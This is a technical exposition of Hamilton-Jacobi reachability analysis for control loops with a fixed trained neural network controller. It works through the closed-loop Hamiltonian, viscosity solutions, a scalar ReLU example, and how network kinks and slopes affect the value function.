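# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability of control loops with a fixed neural network controller

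## Reachable tubes, value functions and neural network controllers

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a moving system will enter a region it must avoid. An engineer specifies how the system moves and which states count as failure, then solves a partial differential equation whose solution separates the dangerous starting states from the safe ones. The mathematics comes from the theory of differential games, in which two players steer one system towards opposite outcomes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automated aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor flight among the method's uses.

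The equation usually includes a search for the best possible control. If a trained neural network already supplies the control, that search is irrelevant, because the aim is to find where the system goes under this particular network. The equation then differs from its usual form in only one term.

### A taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, study a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis along a runway at a constant 5 metres per second. Three numbers fix its situation: the sideways offset $p$ from the centreline, the distance $y$ along the runway, and the angle $\theta$ between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. Together they form the *state* $x$. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the state's rate of change,

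$$\dot x = f(x,u,d).$$

For the aircraft, the offset changes at $5\sin\theta$ metres per second, the distance along the runway at $5\cos\theta$, and the heading at the commanded turn rate, which is the *control* $u$. The *disturbance* $d$ covers inputs not commanded on board, such as a crosswind that pushes the aircraft sideways. Chakraborty and Bansal leave disturbances out of their model.

The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter. Here, these are all states in which the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centreline, and therefore off the runway. The *horizon* is the period the analysis covers, from the present time $t$ to a final time $T$.

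A function $l$ describes the failure set. It is zero or negative on the set and positive elsewhere, and is usually the signed distance to the set. For the aircraft, $l(x)=10-|p|$, the number of metres left before the edge of the runway.

### The tube and the value function

The *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which the system enters the failure set at some time within the horizon. When the system has both a control and a disturbance, a state belongs to the tube if some disturbance can force the system into the failure set despite the best control. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube, which is what safety requires, from the backward reachable *set*, which contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the final time. For example, if an aircraft runs onto the grass after three seconds and is back on the tarmac after six, its starting state is in the six-second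 tube but not in the six-second set.

Membership in the tube is a yes-or-no matter, and differential equations deal in numbers. So the method follows a trajectory and records the lowest value that $l$ reaches along it. The *value function* is that lowest value when the control is the best available and the disturbance the worst:

$$V(x,t)=\inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)),$$

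where $\xi$ is the trajectory that starts from $x$ at time $t$, and $\delta$ is a rule that assigns a disturbance to each control signal without using the control's future.

Suppose the steering is stuck straight ahead, the air is still, and the aircraft is 6 metres right of the centreline with its nose pointing 10 degrees to the right. It drifts outward at $5\sin 10^\circ\approx 0.87$ metres per second. After three seconds it is 8.6 metres from the centreline, so the lowest value of $l$ over that horizon is 1.4. After five seconds it is 10.3 metres away, and the lowest value is $-0.3$. The initial state is therefore outside the three-second tube, with $V$ positive, but inside the five-second tube, with $V$ negative.

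A trajectory touches the failure set exactly when the minimum of $l$ along it is zero or below, so the tube is the region where $V(x,t)\le 0$. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that a positive value guarantees a safe control against every admissible disturbance rule, and that a negative value guarantees a disturbance rule that leads to failure under every control. Their result doesn't settle the case where the value is zero, so counting zero as unsafe is the cautious choice.

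The size of $V$ carries information too. A value of 1.4 means that the aircraft comes no closer than 1.4 metres to the edge.

The disturbance rule in the definition can depend on the control up to the present moment, because a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the control in use. Bansal and colleagues explain that this does not assume a disturbance such as wind actually reacts to the steering.

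### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality

Computing $V$ from its definition would mean searching over every control signal and every disturbance rule from every state. The standard method solves an equation instead:

$$\min\{V_t+H,\ l-V\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

$$H(x,\nabla V)=\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

Here $V_t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes with time at a fixed state, and $\nabla V$ is its gradient, the list of its slopes in each state direction. Control theorists call the equation the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Current work such as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses it in this form.

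A short calculation shows where it comes from. Over a brief interval $h$, the lowest value of $l$ from now on is either the value right now or the lowest value from the next instant on, whichever is smaller:

$$V(x,t)\approx\max_u\min_d\ \min\{\,l(x),\ V(x+hf,\,t+h)\,\}.$$

To first order, $V(x+hf,t+h)$ equals $V+h(V_t+\nabla V\cdot f)$. Subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides leaves $0=\min\{l-V,\ h(V_t+H)\}$. Since $h$ is positive, we can drop it without changing when the minimum is zero.

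At the final time $T$, the remaining trajectory contains only the current state $x$, so $V(x,T)=l(x)$. The solution runs backwards in time from this condition.

The *Hamiltonian* $H$ is the rate at which $V$ changes because the state moves. The dot product $\nabla V\cdot f$ multiplies each slope by the speed in that direction. The maximum over $u$ picks the control that raises $V$ fastest, and the minimum over $d$ then picks the disturbance that lowers it fastest. Let the aircraft's turn rate lie anywhere between $-\bar\omega$ and $\bar\omega$, and let a crosswind add a sideways drift of at most $\bar w$. Then

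$$H=5\sin\theta\,V_p+5\cos\theta\,V_y+\bar\omega\,|V_\theta|-\bar w\,|V_p|.$$

The best steering always turns at the maximum rate towards headings with higher value, which gives the term $\bar\omega|V_\theta|$. The worst wind always blows at full strength towards lower values, which gives the term $-\bar w|V_p|$.

The term $l-V$ keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, which it can never do because $V$ is the minimum of $l$ over a period that includes the present. Without this term, the equation describes $l$ at the final time only, which gives the reachable set instead of the tube.

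The aircraft with stuck steering, in still air, illustrates both terms of the minimum. If it is on the right-hand side and points outward, it is closest to the edge at the end of the horizon, so $V=10-p-5\sin\theta\,(T-t)$. Then $V_t=5\sin\theta$ and the gradient term is $-5\sin\theta$, so they cancel, while $l-V$ stays positive until the final time. If the aircraft instead points inward, with too little time left to get as far out on the other side, it is closest to the edge now, so $V=l$ and $l-V$ is zero. $V_t$ is also zero, and the gradient term is positive. The minimum is zero in both cases.

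Papers differ on two technical points, the Isaacs condition and the direction of time. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) lists the Isaacs condition as a requirement for the equation to hold. Under this condition, swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. It holds automatically when control and disturbance enter the dynamics in separate terms, as they do for the aircraft. Hirsch and colleagues don't need the condition because their definition of $V$ already fixes which side responds to which. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), Wang, Cohen and colleagues use the time remaining as their time variable, which puts a minus sign in front of $V_t$.

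### Why the solution needs a special definition

The equation contains $\nabla V$, but $V$ often has no gradient at some states. Even the starting data, $10-|p|$, have a sharp ridge along the centreline, where the nearest runway edge switches from left to right.

Requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists does not guarantee a unique solution. Bressan (2011), in *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Optimal Control Problems*, gives the example of $|v'(z)|=1$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, with $v=0$ at both ends. No smooth function satisfies it, because the slope would have to be $1$ throughout or $-1$ throughout. Infinitely many zigzag functions satisfy it everywhere except at their corners, but only $1-|z|$ is the intended solution, the distance to the nearer end. In a reachability calculation, choosing the wrong solution would put the boundary of the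 tube in the wrong place.

Bressan selects the right function by adding a small smoothing term, $|v'|-1=\varepsilon v''$, and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. The limit cannot be a zigzag with a valley in its interior, because a smooth approximation to it would have a minimum near the valley. At that minimum the slope is zero, so the left side equals $-1$, but the right side cannot be negative. The smoothing term resembles viscosity in a fluid, hence the name *viscosity solution*.

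The working definition tests $V$ with smooth functions that touch its graph, and needs no smoothing. If a smooth function $\varphi$ equals $V$ at one point and lies on or above it nearby, then the left side of the variational inequality, with the derivatives of $\varphi$ in place of those of $V$, must be at least zero at that point. If $\varphi$ touches from below, the left side must be at most zero. A continuous function that passes both tests everywhere and equals $l$ at the final time is a viscosity solution. Where $V$ is differentiable, the tests reduce to the equation itself. The direction of the two inequalities matters. For example, Bressan shows that $1-|z|$ solves $|v'|-1=0$ in this sense but does not solve $1-|v'|=0$.

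Crandall, Ishii and Lions (1992), in *User's Guide to Viscosity Solutions of Second Order Partial Differential Equations*, set out the general theory, which establishes existence and uniqueness for a wide range of equations while requiring solutions only to be continuous. Their examples include "obstacle problems", equations that impose an upper or lower bound on the solution, as the term $l-V$ does. For reachability, Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution. They assume that the control and disturbance range over closed and bounded sets, that $f$ is continuous, and that speeds grow at most in proportion to the size of the state. They also assume that $f$ is Lipschitz in the state within any bounded region, meaning that the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. With a network in the loop,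 the network's output becomes part of the velocity, so the Lipschitz condition applies to the network as well.

### A neural network as a function of the state

A *policy* $\pi$ is a fixed rule that maps the state, or an observation of it, to a control input. A feedforward network is such a rule, built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to every entry:

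$$z_1=\sigma(W_1x+b_1),\quad z_2=\sigma(W_2z_1+b_2),\ \dots,\quad \pi(x)=W_Lz_{L-1}+b_L.$$

Training sets the weights and offsets. After that they stay put, and the network is an ordinary function, if a complicated one.

The shape of the control function depends on $\sigma$ and on how the controller turns the network's output into a command. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the network is continuous and made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. With $\sigma=\tanh$ it is smooth, though large weights can make it very steep. In other controllers, the network scores each available command, and an argmax step issues the one with the best score. The command then stays constant over regions of the state space and jumps at their borders.

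The best-known controller of the menu type is a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes its 45 ReLU networks, each with 6 layers of 50 neurons. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs, so the policy is a function of the state only if the state includes the previous advisory.

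The taxiing Cessna steers using a network that estimates its offset and heading from a camera image. As long as the surroundings stay fixed and the same state always produces the same image, the steering command is still a function of the state. Nobody can write that function as a formula, but a simulator can evaluate it.

### Three questions about safety

The variational inequality above, with its maximum over $u$, determines whether any control can keep the system safe. Its solution gives the *optimal tube*, the states from which even the best control cannot rule out failure. This tube depends on the physics and the actuator limits, not on the network.

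When a fixed policy supplies the control, the rate of change of the state depends only on the state and any disturbance. Engineers call this system the *closed loop*. The *policy tube* is the set of states from which the closed loop enters the failure set, so the controller keeps the system safe only from states outside it. The policy tube contains the optimal tube, since no policy does better than the best control, and can be much larger.

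*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines the open-loop problem, verifying the network in isolation, as showing that no input in a given set produces an output in a given set of bad outputs. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the system commands a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Bak and Tran point out that open-loop properties, which describe the network in isolation, cannot establish safety on their own, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command and on what the system advises a second later. Their closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu found collisions even though it assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Conversely, an error in the network need not make the control loop unsafe. Chakraborty and Bansal note that the same prediction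 error can be far more dangerous for a fast drone near a wall than in an empty hallway.

Set-propagation tools and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a fixed network both analyze the given controller. Most set-propagation tools push a set of starting states forward through the network and the dynamics. According to Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a forward calculation suits an engineer who has a particular set of starting states in mind, while a backward one maps where safety holds and where it fails, with no starting set chosen in advance.

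## Putting the trained controller into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

When a trained network supplies the control, the command in state $x$ is $\pi(x)$. Writing $\pi(x)$ in place of $u$ removes the maximum from the Hamiltonian $H$ and leaves the Hamiltonian of the closed loop,

$$H_\pi(x,p)=\min_{d}\ p\cdot f(x,\pi(x),d),$$

where $p$ is short for the gradient $\nabla V$. The rest of the variational inequality stays as it was, including the final condition and the term $l-V$. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, make the same substitution. They add the policy to the optimal control problem as a constraint, and the search over actions drops out.

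The Hamiltonian $H_\pi$ contains the network's output but not its weights or derivatives, so solving the equation requires nothing from the network except its output at a given state.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a system with a single state variable,

$$\dot x=x+u+d,$$

with time in seconds. With no control and no disturbance, the state runs away from zero exponentially, much as a balanced stick falls faster the further it leans. The actuator can deliver any $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. Failure means $|x|\ge 2$, so $l(x)=2-|x|$, and the horizon runs from $t=0$ to $T=2$.

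The controller is a very small network with two ReLU neurons:

$$\pi(x)=0.5-\max(0,\,2x+0.5)+\max(0,\,2x-0.5).$$

Below $x=-0.25$, both neurons output zero and the control is $0.5$. Between $-0.25$ and $0.25$, only the first neuron is active, so $\pi(x)=-2x$. Above $0.25$, both are active, their slopes cancel, and the control is $-0.5$. The network therefore computes $-2x$, clipped to the range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$.

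Without a disturbance, the closed loop moves at velocity $g(x)=x+\pi(x)$. This is $-x$ near zero and $x-0.5$ to the right of $0.25$, with the mirror image on the left. From any state with $|x|<0.5$ the system returns towards zero. At $x=0.5$ the control exactly balances the drift, and beyond that point the state escapes along

$$x(t)=0.5+(x_0-0.5)\,e^{t}.$$

It reaches 2 within two seconds if $x_0\ge 0.5+1.5e^{-2}\approx 0.703$. By symmetry, the policy tube is $|x|\ge 0.703$. A system that starts at $0.6$ also reaches 2 eventually, but it is only at $1.24$ after two seconds, so $0.6$ lies outside the two-second tube. As the horizon grows, the edge of the tube moves in towards $0.5$.

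### The worst disturbance against a fixed policy

With the policy fixed, the value function has one optimization left:

$$V^\pi(x,t)=\inf_{d(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)).$$

The two-player definition also needed the rule $\delta$. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes this rule as giving the disturbance a momentary informational advantage over the control. With a fixed policy there is no such advantage, because the starting state and the disturbance signal together determine the whole trajectory, including every control the network issues. A disturbance that reacts to the control still produces one particular signal from each starting state, and the infimum over signals already covers it. The order of moves doesn't matter either, and the Isaacs condition is irrelevant, because there is no maximum to interchange with the minimum over $d$.

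With the controller fixed, the disturbance is the only input left, so the problem becomes an ordinary optimal control problem. The same mathematics applies even though the input is adversarial. *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022) considers the states from which some control leads a system into a target set at a fixed final time, and describes them with the unique viscosity solution of a one-input equation. If we read "disturbance" for "control" and "failure set" for "target set", these states form the backward reachable set of a closed loop. The name of the equation also changes. Isaacs's name is used when there are two competing inputs, as in *HJ-Gauss* (2026), while Chakraborty and Bansal call their fixed-policy version a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality, even though it has no input left to optimize.

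The minimum over $d$ often has a formula. Suppose the disturbance simply adds to the velocity, so that $\dot x=g(x)+d$, and each component $d_i$ can take any value between $-\bar d_i$ and $\bar d_i$. Then

$$p\cdot(g(x)+d)=p\cdot g(x)+\sum_i p_i d_i.$$

Each term of the sum involves a different component, so each can be minimized separately. If $p_i$ is positive, the worst choice is $-\bar d_i$; if $p_i$ is negative, it is $\bar d_i$. Either way the term contributes $-|p_i|\bar d_i$, and

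$$H_\pi(x,p)=p\cdot g(x)-\sum_i |p_i|\,\bar d_i.$$

Gupta and Hwang use this formula with a box that bounds the error of a learned dynamics model. Their version has a plus sign because they write it for a target the system is meant to reach and let the error push the system away from it. They note that an unsafe target requires minimizing over the error instead, which gives the minus sign here.

In the example, let $|d|\le 0.2$. To the right of zero, the value falls as $x$ grows, so $p$ is negative and the worst disturbance is a steady $+0.2$. Near the edge of the tube, the velocity becomes $x-0.3$ and the edge moves from $0.703$ to $0.3+1.7e^{-2}\approx 0.530$, so the state $0.6$ is now unsafe. The value at $x=0$ also drops, from 2 to about $1.83$, because a steady disturbance carries the state most of the way to $0.2$.

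The formula relies on the disturbance entering after the network. An error in the network's *input* is harder to handle. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models this error by giving the controller an estimate $x+e$ in place of the true state $x$. The closed-loop dynamics are then $f(x,\pi(x+e),d)$, and the Hamiltonian is a minimum over $d$ and $e$ together. Because $e$ passes through the network, the expression to minimize can have many local minima. The paper computes the minimum exactly for simple controllers and otherwise bounds it from below, which keeps the result sound.

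Fixing the policy still makes their problem easier in another respect. The standard theory assumes that the control responds to the true state, and optimizing the control from an uncertain estimate is a different game. Paudel and Borquez handle that game by adding the estimate and its uncertainty to the state, which increases the number of dimensions. A fixed policy doesn't optimize anything, so the analysis can treat estimation error as another adversarial input.

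### Values carried along trajectories

If there is no disturbance either, the Hamiltonian is

$$H_\pi(x,p)=p\cdot g(x),$$

which is linear in the gradient. Leave out the term $l-V$ for a moment. The equation is then $V_t+\nabla V\cdot g(x)=0$. Along a trajectory $\xi$ of the closed loop, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}V(\xi(\tau),\tau)=V_t+\nabla V\cdot g(\xi(\tau))=0,$$

so $V$ keeps the same value all the way along. At the final time that value is $l(\xi(T))$, and therefore $V(x,t)=l(\xi(T))$. Mathematicians call this *pure advection*: the equation carries the values of $l$ back along the trajectories, as a current carries dye. It is a linear equation, and the sum of two solutions is a solution.

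But this function only describes where the system ends up, so the tube equation has to keep $l-V$. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, call the two parts of the inequality the *differential branch*, $V_t+H$, and the *obstacle branch*, $l-V$. At every state and time at least one of them is zero. For the undisturbed example the solution is

$$V^\pi(x,t)=\begin{cases}2-|x| & \text{if } |x|\le 0.5,\\[2pt] 1.5-(|x|-0.5)\,e^{T-t} & \text{if } |x|>0.5.\end{cases}$$

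As in the example of the aircraft with stuck steering, the obstacle branch is zero where the system moves inward, and the differential branch is zero where it moves outward. The differential branch is zero there because $V_t=(|x|-0.5)e^{T-t}$ cancels the gradient term. The two formulas agree at $|x|=0.5$ but have different slopes there.

With the obstacle term, the equation is no longer linear, even though nothing is being optimized. We can split the failure function into $l_1=2-x$ for the right-hand limit and $l_2=2+x$ for the left-hand limit. From $x=0.6$ the undisturbed system drifts right to $1.24$, so the lowest value of $l_1$ is $0.76$, at the end, and the lowest value of $l_2$ is $2.6$, at the start, which add up to $3.36$. But $l_1+l_2$ is 4 everywhere, so its lowest value is 4, not the $3.36$ that linearity would require.

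Values do combine under a minimum. If failure means crossing either limit, then $l=\min\{l_1,l_2\}$ and the value is $\min\{0.76,\,2.6\}=0.76$, which matches the formula above. In general, the policy tube for several obstacles is the union of the policy tubes for each one. This holds with a disturbance as well, because every operation involved is a minimum or an infimum. It does not hold for the optimal tube. A car that can dodge either of two obstacles only by steering into the other is in the optimal tube for the pair, but not in the optimal tube for either obstacle alone. With a fixed policy, therefore, an engineer can tell which obstacle makes a starting state unsafe. Gupta and Hwang interpret their results this way, finding that one obstacle's tube misses the permitted starting states and the other's overlaps them.

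The tube equation can also be written as $V_t+\min\{0,H\}=0$. The quantity $\min\{0,H\}$ is the smallest value of $\lambda H$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, as if an adversary could also slow or stop the system. If the adversary stops it where $l$ is lowest, the final value of $l$ equals the lowest value along the trajectory, which is what the tube requires. This form assumes that the dynamics do not depend on time, because a system that paused would otherwise resume with the wrong velocities. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) uses obstacle terms for the time-dependent case, which would include a policy that changes during the manoeuvre.

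### The optimal tube lies inside the policy tube

The equation gives a proof, with disturbances included, that no policy does better than the best control. Provided the network respects the actuator limits, $\pi(x)$ is one of the controls that the maximum ranges over, and for every state and gradient

$$H_\pi(x,p)=\min_d p\cdot f(x,\pi(x),d)\ \le\ \max_u\min_d p\cdot f(x,u,d)=H(x,p).$$

The policy's value function satisfies $\min\{V^\pi_t+H_\pi,\ l-V^\pi\}=0$. Putting the larger $H$ in place of $H_\pi$ cannot lower the left side, so

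$$\min\{V^\pi_t+H,\ l-V^\pi\}\ \ge\ 0.$$

A *subsolution* is a function that satisfies the equation with "at least zero" instead of "equal to zero" and does not exceed $l$ at the final time. By the comparison principle, a standard theorem about viscosity solutions, a subsolution never lies above the true solution. Since $V^\pi$ is a subsolution, $V^\pi\le V$. Wherever $V$ is zero or negative, $V^\pi$ is too, so every state in the optimal tube is also in the policy tube. At kinks, the same argument works with the derivatives of a touching smooth function in place of those of $V^\pi$.

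Givens and colleagues use the comparison principle in training a neural approximation of the optimal value function. They train it towards a subsolution, so that errors tend to enlarge the computed tube rather than leave unsafe states out of it. By the argument above, the exact value function of any admissible policy is already a subsolution. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) proves a related ordering. It treats the Hamiltonian as a maximum over the velocities available at a state, replaces it with a lower estimate based on recorded trajectories, and shows that the resulting safe set lies inside the true one. A fixed policy is an extreme case, since without disturbances it leaves only one available velocity at each state.

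In the example, the best control pushes towards zero at full strength, so for $x>0$ the velocity is $x-1$ without disturbance and $x-0.8$ under the worst disturbance.

| Control | Disturbance | Velocity near the right-hand edge of the tube | Distance from zero where the tube begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | none | $x-0.5$ | 0.703 |
| Network | up to 0.2 | $x-0.3$ | 0.530 |
| Best control | none | $x-1$ | 1.135 |
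| Best control | up to 0.2 | $x-0.8$ | 0.962 |

All four distances come from one expression, $c+(2-c)e^{-2}$, where $c$ is the strongest push towards zero minus the strongest disturbance.

The states between $0.703$ and $1.135$ are in the policy tube but not in the optimal tube, so failures from there are due to the controller. From $x=1$, for instance, the network's control of $-0.5$ is too weak and the system fails after about 1.1 seconds, whereas a control of $-1$ would hold it at $x=1$ indefinitely. A better policy could prevent these failures, and so could a backup controller that took over in time. Beyond $1.135$ no controller can prevent failure, so the remedy has to be a stronger actuator or a restriction on where the system may start.

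One cannot infer the cause of the gap from its size. In this example, the network only outputs controls between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, half of the actuator's range. If the actuator were limited to the same range, the optimal tube would also begin at $0.703$, where the policy tube does, so retraining the network with the same output limit would not help.

The inclusion also depends on using the worst-case disturbance. Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, prove a version for systems that must reach a goal while respecting constraints. The inclusion is reversed there, because the states from which a learned policy succeeds are a subset of those from which success is possible. In two simulated examples without disturbances, the sets they computed were subsets of those from a grid solver. Their proof requires either no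 disturbance or a known worst-case one, and they warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the disturbance is also learned. In the scalar example, suppose the learned disturbance always pushes right with strength $0.2$. The computed tube would correctly begin at $0.530$ on the right. On the left, the push would help the controller, so the computed tube would begin at $-0.876$ and omit the unsafe states between $-0.876$ and $-0.530$.

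The theorem does not rank two policies against each other either. Without disturbances, a controller that always commands $u=-1$ is safe from $x=0.9$, where the network fails, but it drives the system into the left-hand limit from $x=0$, where the network is safe. Neither policy tube contains the other, although both contain the optimal tube. For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty and Bansal found, as they expected, that the tube with perfect perception lies inside the tube with the actual vision network. This nesting is an observation about that aircraft. The theorem does not imply it, because the steering law with perfect perception is just another fixed policy.

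### Advection and simulation

If nothing is left to optimize, one could simulate the closed loop from $x$ to the final time and record the lowest value of $l$ along the way. Pure advection may therefore seem to be no different from simulation.

For a single starting state without disturbances, that is correct. The running minimum along the simulated trajectory *is* $V^\pi(x,t)$. The discrete-time version makes this plain. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, observe that in a deterministic closed loop the optimizations over control and disturbance disappear. In the sign convention used here, what remains is

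$$V^\pi(x)=\min\{\,l(x),\ V^\pi(x^+)\,\},$$

where $x^+$ is the next state under the policy. This is the bookkeeping of a simulation, written backwards. Rubies-Royo and colleagues use the equivalence directly and compute the value at a state by simulating one trajectory from it.

Solving the equation is more useful when the question concerns all states. The value at $x$ depends on the value at the next state, which many other trajectories also pass through, so a solver that works backwards from the final time computes that value once for all of them. For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 hours for the whole analysis. They estimated that simulating a trajectory from every grid state would take 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per trajectory. This comparison somewhat overstates the equation's advantage, because most of the simulation time went on rendering camera images and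 running the network at every step, while the reachability method did this once per grid state and stored the resulting commands. A simulator that interpolated the same stored commands would also avoid most of that time.

A map of all states also shows failures that occupy a small region. In the same study, a random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find one failure caused by a particular runway marking.

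Disturbances make the bigger difference, because one simulation per state is then no longer enough. With a disturbance of at most $0.2$, the equation places the earlier starting state $0.6$ inside the tube, and a steady push of $0.12$ is enough to cause failure. If a tester instead draws a new random disturbance every tenth of a second, uniformly between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, the pushes largely cancel. The final state averages about $1.24$ with a standard deviation of about $0.19$, so the failure limit is four standard deviations away, and 10,000 runs would probably all end safely. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a simulated rover, 10,000 random trajectories from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. Searching for the worst signal instead of sampling at random would require an optimization over whole signals from every starting state. The equation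 replaces this with a minimum over a single value of $d$ at each state and time.

The solution's gradient points towards states from which the same policy keeps a wider margin. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) builds on this by proving that the value function of any policy is a control barrier function, which a safety filter can use to correct unsafe commands. An engineer can thus start with a mediocre policy and use its value function to improve on it.

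Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is no more accurate than simulating the same model. Errors in $f$ affect both, and a numerical solution adds its own errors between grid points. For one known starting state and no disturbance, simulation takes less computation and is usually more precise. Simulation is also a useful check on a computed tube. If a simulated run fails from a state with positive computed value, the computation is wrong there. When disturbances are present, however, safe runs cannot prove the computation right, no matter how many there are.

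## How kinks, jumps and steep slopes in the network affect the solution

The shape of the control function determines whether a starting state has only one trajectory and how abruptly the value function can change between neighbouring states. Kinks in ReLU networks, steep slopes from large weights and jumps in argmax controllers have very different effects.

### Kinks

A ReLU network is Lipschitz, because every layer is. Suppose a unit change in the state alters the velocity directly by at most $L_x$, a unit change in the control alters it by at most $L_u$, and the network's own Lipschitz constant is $L_\pi$. The closed loop is then Lipschitz with constant

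$$L=L_x+L_uL_\pi.$$

Bansal and colleagues make the standard assumption that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous in the state, which helps guarantee exactly one trajectory for each starting state and choice of inputs. A ReLU policy preserves this property, so by the theorem of Hirsch and colleagues, the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution.

Continuity alone would not guarantee a unique trajectory. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) gives the example $\dot x=\sqrt{|x|}$. A system that starts at zero can stay there for any length of time and then leave, so it has infinitely many trajectories. The slope of $\sqrt{|x|}$ is infinite at zero, which is impossible for a ReLU network with finite weights.

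One might still expect every kink in the network to leave a kink in $V^\pi$. To see why it usually doesn't, take a trajectory that crosses the surface where one neuron switches on. Let $n$ be the normal to the surface, $f^-$ the velocity just before the crossing and $f^+$ the velocity just after. A neighbouring trajectory, displaced by $\delta x$, reaches the surface later by $-n^\top\delta x/(n^\top f^-)$, or earlier if this number is negative. In the meantime, one trajectory moves at $f^-$ and the other at $f^+$. Adding the resulting difference to $\delta x$ gives a displacement of $\Xi\,\delta x$ after the crossing, where

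$$\Xi=I+\frac{(f^+-f^-)\,n^\top}{n^\top f^-}.$$

*Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general form of this *saltation matrix* that also covers systems whose state itself jumps, such as a robot leg that hits the ground. The formula requires the trajectory to cross the surface at an angle, so that $n^\top f^-$ is not zero.

Where the equation keeps $V$ constant along trajectories, the gradient just before the crossing is $\Xi^\top$ times the gradient just after it. At a ReLU kink the control is continuous, so $f^+=f^-$, $\Xi$ is the identity matrix, and the gradient does not jump.

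In the scalar example from the previous section, $\dot x=x+\pi(x)$, the network computes $-2x$ clipped to $\pm0.5$, so it has kinks at $x=\pm0.25$. States near the kinks move inward and are closest to failure at the start, so $V^\pi=l$ there and the kinks do not affect it. They do affect the final value $l(\xi(T))$, but its slope remains continuous. Over the two-second horizon, the slope is $-e^{-2}\approx-0.135$ on both sides of $x=0.25$, while the second derivative jumps from 0 on the left to about $-1.08$ on the right.

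A trajectory that runs along a kink surface for some time is an exception. For example, under $\dot x=\max(0,x)$ and $\dot y=1$, a trajectory that starts at $x=0$ stays on the kink. Neighbouring trajectories on the right move away from it exponentially, while those on the left stay at a constant distance, so after two seconds the sensitivities on the two sides differ by a factor of 7.39. This difference does not arise when a trajectory touches the surface only for an instant.

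Most kinks in $V^\pi$ come instead from $l$, which has a ridge wherever the nearest part of the failure set changes, or from the minimum over time. In the scalar example, the slope of $V^\pi$ at time zero is $-1$ just inside $x=0.5$ and $-e^2\approx-7.39$ just outside. From $0.49$ the system is closest to failure immediately, and from $0.51$ it is closest two seconds later. The slope jumps because the moment of closest approach jumps from one end of the horizon to the other. If that moment moved gradually with the starting state, the slope would normally change gradually too.

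These kinks are a problem for theorems that assume a smooth value function. DeepReach is a method that trains a neural network to represent $V$. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that its approximations converge to the true solution as the largest training error goes to zero. The proof assumes that $V$ has locally Lipschitz gradients. The scalar example violates this assumption at $0.5$ and also at $0$, where $l$ has its ridge. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation in the controller would remove neither kink.

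### Slopes

Consider two trajectories $\xi$ and $\eta$ that start at $x$ and $y$ and experience the same disturbance. Their velocities differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so this distance grows by a factor of at most $e^{L(T-t)}$ by the end of the horizon. At every moment, the values of $l$ on the two trajectories differ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(l)$ times the distance. The same bound applies to their minimum over time, and taking the infimum over disturbances does not weaken it. At time zero this gives

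$$\mathrm{Lip}(V^\pi)\le \mathrm{Lip}(l)\,e^{LT}.$$

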